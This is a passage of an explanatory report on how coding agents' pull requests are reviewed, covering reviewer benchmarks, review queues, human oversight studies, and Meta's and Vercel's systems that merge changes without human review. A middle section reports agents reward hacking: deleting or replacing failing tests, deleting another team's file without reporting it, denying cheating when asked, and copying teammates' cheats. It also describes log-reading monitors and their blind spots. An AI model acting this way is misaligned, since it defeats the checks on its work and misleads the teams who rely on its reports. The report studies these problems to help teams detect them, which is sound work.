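Balanced has better precision and recall than Lite, but Lite makes more critical findings per review (0.58 against 0.41). Developers fixed 60% of Lite's critical findings and 70% of Balanced's, or about 35 per 100 reviews for Lite and 29 for Balanced. The agent that tidies up Balanced's findings may discard some serious bugs that developers would have fixed. Balanced makes up for this with more findings of moderate severity.

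ReviewBench ranks reviewers by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which weights them equally. By that measure, Max is only slightly better than Balanced in live use, at 69 to 67. Equal weighting is sensible when a developer reads every comment and then checks the code herself. If nobody checks the change after the AI reviewer, recall should count for much more, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of an agent's time, while a missed problem reaches customers.

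### What the benchmarks leave out

Precision and recall both require a list of the real defects, and nobody has a complete one. Benchmarks instead score reviewers against a chosen list of accepted answers, often called *golden* findings.

Suppose a pull request contains ten defects, and the benchmark's makers know of four. An AI reviewer makes six comments. Three match the list, two describe real defects that aren't on it, and one is wrong. The benchmark reports a precision of 50% (three of six) and a recall of 75% (three of four). The true precision is 83% (five of six), and the true recall is 50% (five of ten). The incomplete list makes the reviewer seem both noisier and more thorough than it is.

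For self-review, the defects missing from a benchmark's list matter most. A list drawn from human comments, AI findings or both leaves out any defect that all of its sources overlooked. ReviewBench uses several sources, which should make its list longer, but errors that all current models share may still be under-represented. GitHub's recall figures for live pull requests have the same limitation, because the company estimates them by comparing Copilot's comments with issues that people or other agents raised.

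The choice of list can change the result enormously. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether eight leading models raised the same issues as human reviewers on 350 pull requests from active open-source projects. Given only the diff, the models found 15% to 31% of those issues. Kumar concludes that AI review remains far below human experts.

That conclusion is probably too strong today. The tests date from March 2026, and current reviewers are newer models that can search the whole repository and run the code. Human comments are also a flawed standard. Most of the review comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified at Microsoft were not about defects. If a human commented only on an untidy variable name, a model that instead reported a serious bug the human had missed would score zero on that pull request. The low scores show that AI reviewers and people flag different things, which is a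 reason to use both, but they do not measure the share of bugs that the models miss.

Some companies avoid incomplete lists of bugs by inserting the bugs themselves. Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, had a language model insert 580 bugs and rule violations into 100 pull requests. DeepSource objects in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* that there is no evidence that invented bugs resemble the ones programmers make. AI reviewers may also find it easier to detect the kinds of bugs that a model would generate.

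DeepSource also sells code-checking tools, so it has a reason to criticise, but its best example is hard to dismiss. The review company Greptile scored 82% in its own test on five repositories, and 45% when its rival Augment Code later ran an evaluation on the same five. The first test had only 50 data points, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, but the gap is more than three times that. Differences in settings, product versions or what counted as a match must explain most of it. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* itself concedes that most benchmark publishers are vendors and that the vendor's own product often wins.

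A team can reduce these problems by testing AI reviewers on its own past code reviews. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, did this with a benchmark also called ReviewBench but unrelated to GitHub's. *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) explains how the company turned trusted reviewers' comments on its own code into specific issues for an AI reviewer to find. For the online shop, such a benchmark would include the comment about proportional discounts. A good score would show that the AI reviewer knows the shop's rules, which no public benchmark can establish, but the test would still cover only what the shop's reviewers had noticed.

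Companies also measure how often developers act on a reviewer's comments. In GitHub's experiments, developers addressed 76% of Max's critical findings. This rate is fairly good evidence that the comments are useful when a busy person decides which ones are worth her time. It is much weaker evidence when the code's author is an agent that revises its work in response to almost any comment, because a wrong suggestion might then count as a success. The rate also doesn't measure how many defects the reviewer missed, as Qodo notes on its page.

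### How far to trust an agent's report of success

When a coding agent finishes, it reports what it did and usually says that the tests pass. This report can be false because the agent made an honest mistake, as in the refund fix, or because it cheated. In *reward hacking*, an agent satisfies the check on its work without doing the work, for example by deleting a failing test.

The best recent figures on cheating come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its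 purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using and finished without filing a report.

Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company's name is a poor guide to how often its models cheat, since Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

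These percentages don't measure the chance that a given pull request contains a cheat, which depends on the task, how easy it is to cheat and what the team checks. But they vary enough to affect how a team treats an agent's report. If a model cheats in half of such tests, its statement that all tests pass is very weak evidence until someone has looked at what happened to the tests. Honest mistakes are probably the greater danger with a model that cheats in under 1%. Gray Swan's test does not measure those, so the agent that wrote the refund fix would have had a perfect score for honesty.

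Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute detected the cheating by having another language model read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions and look for steps that broke the rules or went outside the task. The researchers compared this monitor with examples that people had identified by hand, and they describe the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

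For a pull request, the equivalent is to have the reviewer read the session log as well as the diff. If an agent replaced a failing test of the accounting system with one that always passes, the log would show the original failure. But a log can run to thousands of lines, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. Efroni instead builds opportunities to cheat into the tasks, so that a simple program can detect whether the agent takes them. A software team can similarly have CI report any change to existing tests, or keep a few tests where the agent cannot read or edit them.

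Rejecting one cheat does not necessarily prevent the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In the first experiment, the agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, much like code at a merge gate that depends only on CI. A third of them cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too.

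Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Most agents copied it even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. The habit also carried over to new problems with no earlier submissions to copy. On these, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

These agents worked in groups with a shared record of submissions, but a pull request is also a shared record, because it keeps rejected commits and the comments on them. Copilot's follow-up sessions also retain context from earlier ones. After rejecting a change in which the agent tampered with a test, a team might do better to start again from the original issue in a new session without access to the rejected attempt.

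## What agent output does to human reviewers

Even the most expensive of GitHub's AI reviews misses about a third of known issues, so many teams still want a person to read each change before it merges. But agents now write code much faster than people can read it, as the essay *Agentic Code Review* points out.

### Why delays grow before the team is full

Suppose the online shop's developers can review 10 pull requests a day and receive 8. If agents raise the number to 9.5, the team can still review everything that arrives, but each pull request takes four times as long to get through. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the average time is

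W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of reviews the team can complete in a day, λ is the number of pull requests that arrive in a day, and W is the time a pull request spends waiting and being reviewed. If μ is 10 and λ is 8, W is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If λ rises to 9.5, W is 1/(10 − 9.5), or two days.

The review itself takes a tenth of a day on average in both cases, and the rest is waiting. Queues form because pull requests arrive unevenly. On a quiet day the developers run out of changes to review and cannot save the spare time for later. After a busy day, they can catch up only at the difference between the review rate μ and the arrival rate λ. A backlog of six pull requests takes about three days to clear with 8 arrivals a day, and about twelve days with 9.5.

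| Arrivals per day | Average time | Pull requests open on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

At 10 or more arrivals a day the queue never settles. A team that receives 12 falls two further behind every day.

The formula assumes that pull requests arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. It treats the team as one reviewer who takes pull requests in order, and it assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that no change comes back for another review.

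Coding agents lengthen the review queue in several ways. A developer running six agents may open six pull requests within an hour. Repeat reviews add to the load. If one review in five ends with a request for changes and then another review, 8 new pull requests a day produce 10 reviews, which takes up all the capacity of a team that can do 10 a day. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Teams also cannot easily tell in advance which reviews will be quick. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict comment counts and time to merge from what is visible when a pull request opens, with only modest success.

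The least realistic assumption is that μ, the rate at which reviewers complete reviews, stays fixed. Reviewers who fall behind can read less of each change, which raises μ and shortens the queue, so a manager who tracks only delays would see an improvement.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of coding tools and gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

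The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters already produced more than their colleagues. This staggered difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday, but it cannot rule out that some developers changed other habits in the month they took up AI.

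Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that adopting and using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, and they cannot say how much of the remaining rise AI caused. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The median size of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

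The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the extra work was approved without comment or left to AI reviewers. By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume three times as large.

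The delays fit the queue model. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this figure fell in early 2026. But among pull requests that received a written human comment, the equivalent figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company shortened the overall wait by sending fewer changes through the slow queue.

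Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and their share did not rise when a developer started using AI. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts are a rough measure and miss any fault that nobody has noticed. The shop's wrong refunds for coats and scarves might go on for months before a customer complained. The share of reverts can also fall because the volume of changes grows faster than anyone's ability to spot faults. Even if quality did hold steady, the human reading that disappeared may have caught few serious faults, or the AI reviewers may now catch the faults that people used to catch. The company introduced AI review for everyone at about the same time, so its records cannot separate these two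 explanations.

### From code to releases

If people limit how fast software gets finished, the gains from AI should be smaller for releasing code than for writing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the year of adoption may have been using it privately.

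Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone led developers to produce about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits rose by 180% and pull requests by about 150%, but releases rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by treating AI output and human effort as complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. To see how strong a limit this is, suppose code C and human effort H have equal weight. The standard formula for output with that elasticity is

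Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

The largest drop in the study comes before a pull request opens, between lines of code and commits, so the study does not show that review is the main obstacle. The later drop, from pull requests to releases, may partly reflect release schedules, since a project that releases once a month may just put more changes into each release. Failed builds can also hold up work. O'Reilly reports that CircleCI, which sells CI services, analysed 28 million automated runs and found that activity had risen by 59% while the median team's activity on its main branch fell by 7%.

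However, many engineers blame review when asked directly. In a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). The survey had 377 respondents in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI reviewer and gains if companies believe that people cannot keep up. In the same survey, 38% said that review had become slower since they adopted AI, but 25% said it had become faster.

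Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Yet 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Much of this manual review must therefore happen without full understanding of the code.

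In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Verifying the flags removes false alarms but doesn't find the defects the AI reviewer missed.

### Confidence and missed defects

People can miss a coding agent's mistakes even when they have time to check its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

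Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, so laziness does not explain the misses. In 23 of these tasks the check was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40 they examined a risk raised by the task's requirements, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. Participants misread that evidence in five cases, and in four others they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

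One task closely resembled the shop's refunds. The agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge would necessarily expose this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. As with the coat and the scarf, the reviewer had to think of the right case. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time but another task's defect only 8% of the time, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

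People who fixed a defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, but a developer whose review load has doubled would still find it hard to spend longer on each change.

Between the two rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, mainly because they aimed their checks better, but their confidence barely changed. A visible failure may also have made them briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the evidence is weak, but it raises the possibility that reliable agents make their rare mistakes harder to catch.

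Most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers, and professionals who know their own code might do better. The seven who rated themselves advanced fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. But each participant had only one function to check and no queue of other people's changes.

Distrust of AI does not reliably make up for these weaknesses. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones but reported checking both in largely the same ways. Trust can also affect which faults a reviewer looks for. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code labelled as AI-written, found that participants who trusted AI more expected untidy code but few logical errors. One test manager paid such code little attention unless there was time to spare.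 Participants who trusted AI less concentrated on the logic. That is probably the better approach, since 19 developers interviewed for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) said that AI tends to write valid code with subtle bugs that are hard to see by simple inspection.

### Approval without reading

Reviewers have probably approved changes after little or no reading for as long as approval has been compulsory. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests received a silent approval both before and after the surge. Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, AI raised the silent share from about 56% to 69%.

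A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it. A fix for one missing character may need no comment, and in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who caught defects spent more of their time not typing. But the platform's record looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour or a second. It also may not show who read the code. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech startup where an agent read the code and an engineer checked the agent's findings before approving.

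Agent pull requests often receive no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large public dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer on 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026. The median time to merge was 11 minutes for those by OpenAI's Codex. Some developers may have read the code on their own machines before opening the pull request, which would leave no trace on GitHub.

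Approving a pull request without reading it matters more when an agent wrote the code, because the developer who set the task may not have read the code either. The developer may have relied on the reviewer to read it, while the reviewer relied on the tests. In that case, customers are using code that nobody understands.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises studies from before coding agents, which found that a smaller share of reviewers' comments are useful when a change touches more files, and that modules have more defects after release when their reviewers lack expertise in them. These are correlations, but they suggest that reviews are likely to suffer most when changes are large or reviewers don't know the code well. Agents plausibly worsen both conditions, by making changes larger and by letting developers submit code in parts of the program they hardly know.

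In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely reports complaints that some developers now approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments. These complaints are anecdotal, but a person who follows that rule misses every defect that the AI reviewer misses, so their approval adds no protection.

### What developers read and what they delegate

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and kept 203 responses after discarding many that looked careless, duplicated or machine-written. Of the 203 users, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

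When asked how they review agents' code, 63% of respondents said they compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 53% tried to understand the approach behind the change. Fewer relied on automated tests or CI (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). Comparing code with its requirements is a sensible way to save effort and would probably expose a missing feature, but it would not have exposed the refund error, because the shop had not specified in its written request how to divide a discount.

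The respondents most often granted agents a high degree of autonomy in testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least often in planning (34%) and in security and compliance (39%). Handing testing to agents is risky if the reviewer then treats a passing test as independent evidence, as the shop's test with the two lamps showed.

Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while the kind of work explained only about 2%. Two colleagues may therefore supervise the same kind of change differently, so a team cannot assume a common level of care unless it agrees on one.

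Developers who read an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. While writing code, an agent may ask permission to run a command or open a file of passwords, and the effects may never appear in the diff. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance.

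*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed another 116 people. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and almost all had accepted AI code that they later found had a subtle bug. The more careful readers reported this less often, with a fairly strong correlation of −0.53. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and developers who read little may also fail to notice some of the bugs they accept, in which case careful reading helps more than the correlation suggests.

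*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should stop asking people to approve routine changes. Agents would check every change, and people would review only high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. With fewer pull requests to read, reviewers would have more time for each. The plan works only if somebody can tell in advance which changes are risky, but in LeadDev's survey 68% of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. The shop's refund fix changed one formula and passed its tests, so it would probably have counted as routine.

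## Systems that merge changes without human review

A company that exempts routine changes from human review needs a definition of "routine" that software can apply. Meta has published the most detailed definition, in an account of a system called RADAR. Vercel, a web-hosting company, has published figures from a trial in which some low-risk pull requests had a human reviewer and others did not. Both companies report that exempt changes caused less trouble than the rest. This is expected if the sorting works, and it doesn't show whether human review would have prevented some of the trouble that exempt changes did cause.

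### How RADAR sorts changes

Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) because its reviewers were falling behind. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of diffs per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The diffs also roughly doubled in length, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

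RADAR puts each diff through a series of checks. A diff that passes all of them can land, Meta's term for merging, without anyone reading it. A diff that fails one goes to a human reviewer. The checks depend on where the diff came from:

| Source of the diff | What Meta vets in advance | AI review of each diff | Default risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed codemod | The program that makes the edits | No | None |
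| AI codemod | Its configuration | Yes | P20 |
| RACER runbook | Its record over 60 days | Yes | P20, or P50 if on an approved list |
| Human author | The author's role and on-call duties | Yes | P5 |

A *codemod* is a program that makes the same kind of edit throughout a codebase, such as renaming a function. When a codemod follows fixed rules, Meta's staff can check the program once and accept all its edits, but a language model's edits vary from file to file, so each diff needs its own check. RACER, Meta's coding agent for routine maintenance, works from *runbooks*, which are prewritten prompts that each cover one job, such as deleting unused code.

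The last column refers to the *Diff Risk Score*, a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a diff is to cause harm, mainly a *production incident* (a failure in the live service). RADAR uses the score as a percentile, so P5 admits only the 5% of diffs with the lowest scores, P20 the lowest 20%, and P50 the lowest 50%.

People face a stricter limit than an agent does, probably because a runbook does one narrow job thousands of times and builds up a record, while a person's next diff could be anything. But Adams and colleagues acknowledge that human and agent authorship overlap. If a developer has a coding agent write a diff and submits it from her own account, RADAR treats her as the author.

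These limits are defaults that each division of the company can change. One division set its limit for automated diffs so loosely that the score has practically no effect, and the division relies on the AI reviewer instead.

### One agent-written diff on its way through

Suppose the online shop ran the same system, with a runbook called "Remove unused functions". The agent finds `old_delivery_fee`, which calculated delivery charges at last year's prices. It searches the source code, finds nothing that calls the function, deletes its 14 lines, runs the tests and submits the diff.

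RADAR first checks the runbook's record. In the past 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents, and people must have reverted or rejected few of its diffs. It must also have landed enough diffs for its record to be meaningful. The shop's runbook qualifies because it has landed 300 diffs without trouble, but a runbook with identical instructions and a history of reverts would not. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code. It also excludes any runbook whose name contains certain words, including "test", so that agents don't alter the testing system unsupervised.

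Each runbook also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 diffs. The shop has set this runbook's cap at 50, and the diff is the twelfth of the day.

RADAR next applies fixed rules about the code itself. It sends a diff to a person if the diff touches open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on the accuracy of company accounts) or code for which the company requires extra reviews. The delivery function doesn't fall into any of these categories.

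The diff's risk score puts it at the 12th percentile, so 88% of diffs look riskier. The company has put this runbook on its approved list, which has a limit of P50, so the diff passes. It would also have passed at P20, but not at P5. Because a percentile only ranks a diff against others, P50 doesn't cap the actual risk. If agents made every diff in the company riskier, and the company ranked each diff against other recent ones, P50 would still admit the safer half, even though that half would be more dangerous than before.

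The AI reviewer then reads the code and sorts each edit into a category. Meta's safe categories include formatting, comments, extra logging, new tests and the removal of dead code. Warning signs include logic errors, security holes and large structural changes, and a diff with any of these goes to a person. To accept a diff, the reviewer must also give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10. In this case, it classifies the deletion as dead code removal and gives it a score of 9.

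A score of 8 is the model's own rating, not an 80% chance that the diff is safe, and Adams and colleagues do not report how often diffs with that score turn out to be harmful. The reviewer can also pass some changes to the program's behavior if it rates them correct and low-risk, so exempt diffs are not limited to code cleanup.

The diff now waits four hours, a period the shop chose, during which anyone can reject it. Ordinary review requires somebody to approve a diff, but this system merges it unless somebody rejects it in time. Nobody looks at this diff, so it merges when the four hours are up.

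Suppose the function was in use after all. A settings file names it, and the accounting software runs it at the end of each month to issue credit notes for old orders. The agent searched only source code, so it missed the settings file. The tests don't cover the monthly job, the diff is tiny, and the runbook has a good record. A colleague glancing at the 14 deleted lines would probably have approved the change too, unless she knew about the credit notes.

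After the failure, the runbook loses its clean record, and people have to review its diffs again. This stops the agent from repeating the mistake indefinitely, but at 50 diffs a day, the runbook could already have landed 1,000 more in the 20 working days before the end of the month.

By contrast, the rule about Sarbanes-Oxley might well have sent the refund fix to a person, because refunds affect the company's accounts. The AI reviewer might have done the same because the fix changes a business rule. Either check could have done this without detecting the error in the formula, so RADAR would have protected the shop only because the mistake was in a sensitive part of the code.

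Human authors can also land a diff immediately if it passes the first set of checks, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If the diff passes stricter checks too, the company can skip the later review as well. The author can always ask for a reviewer instead.

### What Meta's figures can establish

When Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs, landed 331,720 of them, and handled up to 25,000 a day. They report that RADAR-reviewed diffs were reverted at a third of the rate of other diffs and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

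These differences are large, and statistical tests make chance a very unlikely explanation. But RADAR is designed to select safe diffs, so the diffs it selects should cause fewer problems than the rest even if human review is useful.

The ratio that Meta reports could hide an increase in incidents. Suppose simple diffs cause one incident per 100,000 when people review them and two when nobody does, while complex diffs, which people always review, cause 100 per 100,000. If the company stops reviewing simple diffs, their incident rate doubles but is still a fiftieth of the rate for complex diffs, the same ratio that Meta reports.

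The Diff Risk Score alone could produce much of the gap. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the 10% of diffs that the score rates riskiest include 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged diff is then six times as likely as the average diff to cause an incident, and an unflagged diff is 0.44 times as likely, so the rates would differ 13.5-fold even if both groups were reviewed the same way.

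The denominator also makes RADAR look somewhat better. The published rates are shares of all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including more than 200,000 that it didn't land. Some of those may never have landed, so they couldn't have been reverted. If all the reverts and incidents came from the diffs that RADAR did land, the true ratios would be up to 1.6 times higher but still low, at roughly a half for reverts and one in 31 for incidents.

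A footnote gives more direct evidence of what review would have changed. It is awkwardly worded, but it seems to mean that experts examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. However, the company was assessing its own system in hindsight. Adams and colleagues also don't give the number of incidents, which matters because none of four would be much weaker evidence than none of 200.

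Meta also relaxed a risk limit from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not reduce safety. RADAR approved 60% of eligible diffs after the change, but they do not report the earlier rate. They give safety figures only for all 535,290 diffs together, so readers cannot compare diffs landed under the old limit with those landed under the new one.

Meta could test what human review adds by picking eligible diffs at random, sending half to human reviewers, and comparing the incident rates of the two halves. At thousands of diffs a day, even rare incidents would soon be numerous enough to compare. A second method needs no change in policy. Diffs at the 49th and 51st percentiles have almost the same predicted risk, but under a P50 limit only those at the 49th can skip review, so a difference in their incident rates would be fair evidence of what review adds.

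Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. They may mean that diffs with human reviewers took 330% longer (4.3 times as long), which would make the reduction about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70%. They also report a 35% reduction in the median time that diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review.

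### Vercel's trial

Vercel's system is much simpler. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository that holds the company's website, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboard, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. All of them used to need a person's approval. Merging took 29 hours on average, yet reviewers approved more than half of the pull requests without a comment, and 18% within five minutes.

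Vercel now uses Google's Gemini model to label each pull request as high or low risk, based on its diff, title and description. Changes to payments, security, infrastructure, stored data or the way users log in are high-risk and still need a human reviewer. Changes to styling, documentation, tests and features that are switched off are low-risk, and Vercel's agent approves them, which satisfies the merge gate. Whatever the model decides, a pull request that changes 100 files or more is high-risk, and some files need approval from designated people. Because an outsider may write text in a pull request to mislead such a classifier, companies give it few powers beyond choosing a label.

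The label depends on how much harm a change could do, so a low-risk pull request gets approved even if it contains a bug. RADAR's AI reviewer, by contrast, also looks for mistakes.

Vercel's model has to quote lines from the diff before it labels a change's risk, which stops it from relying on a reassuring title. If it finds no evidence of risk, it chooses "low". This works better for dangerous lines than for missing ones. Suppose a developer adds a page where a shop's customers can see their past orders, but forgets the check that stops them from seeing other people's. Because the check is missing, the model has nothing to quote. Vercel tuned the model to err towards "high", and it gives that label to 93% of changes that affect data integrity and 92% of those that affect security. The remaining 7 to 8% count as low-risk, perhaps correctly in some cases.

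Vercel introduced the system in stages. For about three weeks, the model labelled pull requests while staff compared its labels with their own judgement. Vercel then showed the labels to engineers, who could report mistakes. It stopped requiring human review for low-risk pull requests only after that.

Vercel's main result comes from 1,184 low-risk pull requests. The company merged 671 of them without a human reviewer and reverted none. The other 513 had a reviewer, and the company reverted two (0.39%). Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference.

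The statement is accurate, but the trial could have measured only a very large difference. When n pull requests produce no reverts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Vercel used is

3.84/(n + 3.84)

For 671 pull requests this comes to 0.57%, which Vercel rounds to 0.6%. That is higher than the 0.39% for reviewed pull requests, so the data are consistent with review either preventing some reverts or having no effect. If two reverts fell at random among the 1,184 pull requests, both would land in the reviewed group 19% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.39%, Vercel would have needed about 6,000 pull requests in each group.

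The groups also differed from the start, because authors chose whether to ask for a review. Engineers are more likely to want a second opinion when they are unsure of a change, so the reviewed changes may have been harder. Review could then have prevented several reverts and still left the reviewed group with more reverts than the unreviewed group. Engineers may also have asked for review when they needed it, in which case the result supports letting authors choose but not abolishing review.

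Another of Vercel's figures illustrates how much sorting pull requests by risk can affect revert rates. Before the trial, when a human approved every pull request, the company reverted 1.7% of them. During the trial, it reverted the low-risk pull requests that people reviewed at less than a quarter of that rate. This gap is wider than the threefold one at Meta, even though people approved the changes in both cases. The comparison is rough because there were only two reverts, but selecting low-risk changes would produce a gap like this.

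The headline figure of 58% doesn't quite match the other figures. In the comparison, 57% of the low-risk pull requests skipped review and all the high-risk ones required human review, so the share for the whole repository should have been below 57%. Vercel may have taken the 58% from a different period.

During the trial, one change caused an incident that made Vercel restore an earlier version of the site. It altered a redirect, a rule that sends visitors from one address to another. The classifier had labelled the change high-risk, and a person reviewed, approved and merged it. In this one case, the classifier correctly recognised that the change could do damage, but the reviewer misjudged whether it would. Sorting changes by risk helps only if the reviewers who receive the risky ones are good at finding faults.

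Vercel has some evidence that human reviews improved. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27% of high-risk pull requests, up from 6%, though the classifier's warning may have prompted some of these concerns, since it tells the reviewer why a change is risky. The share of high-risk pull requests that people rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

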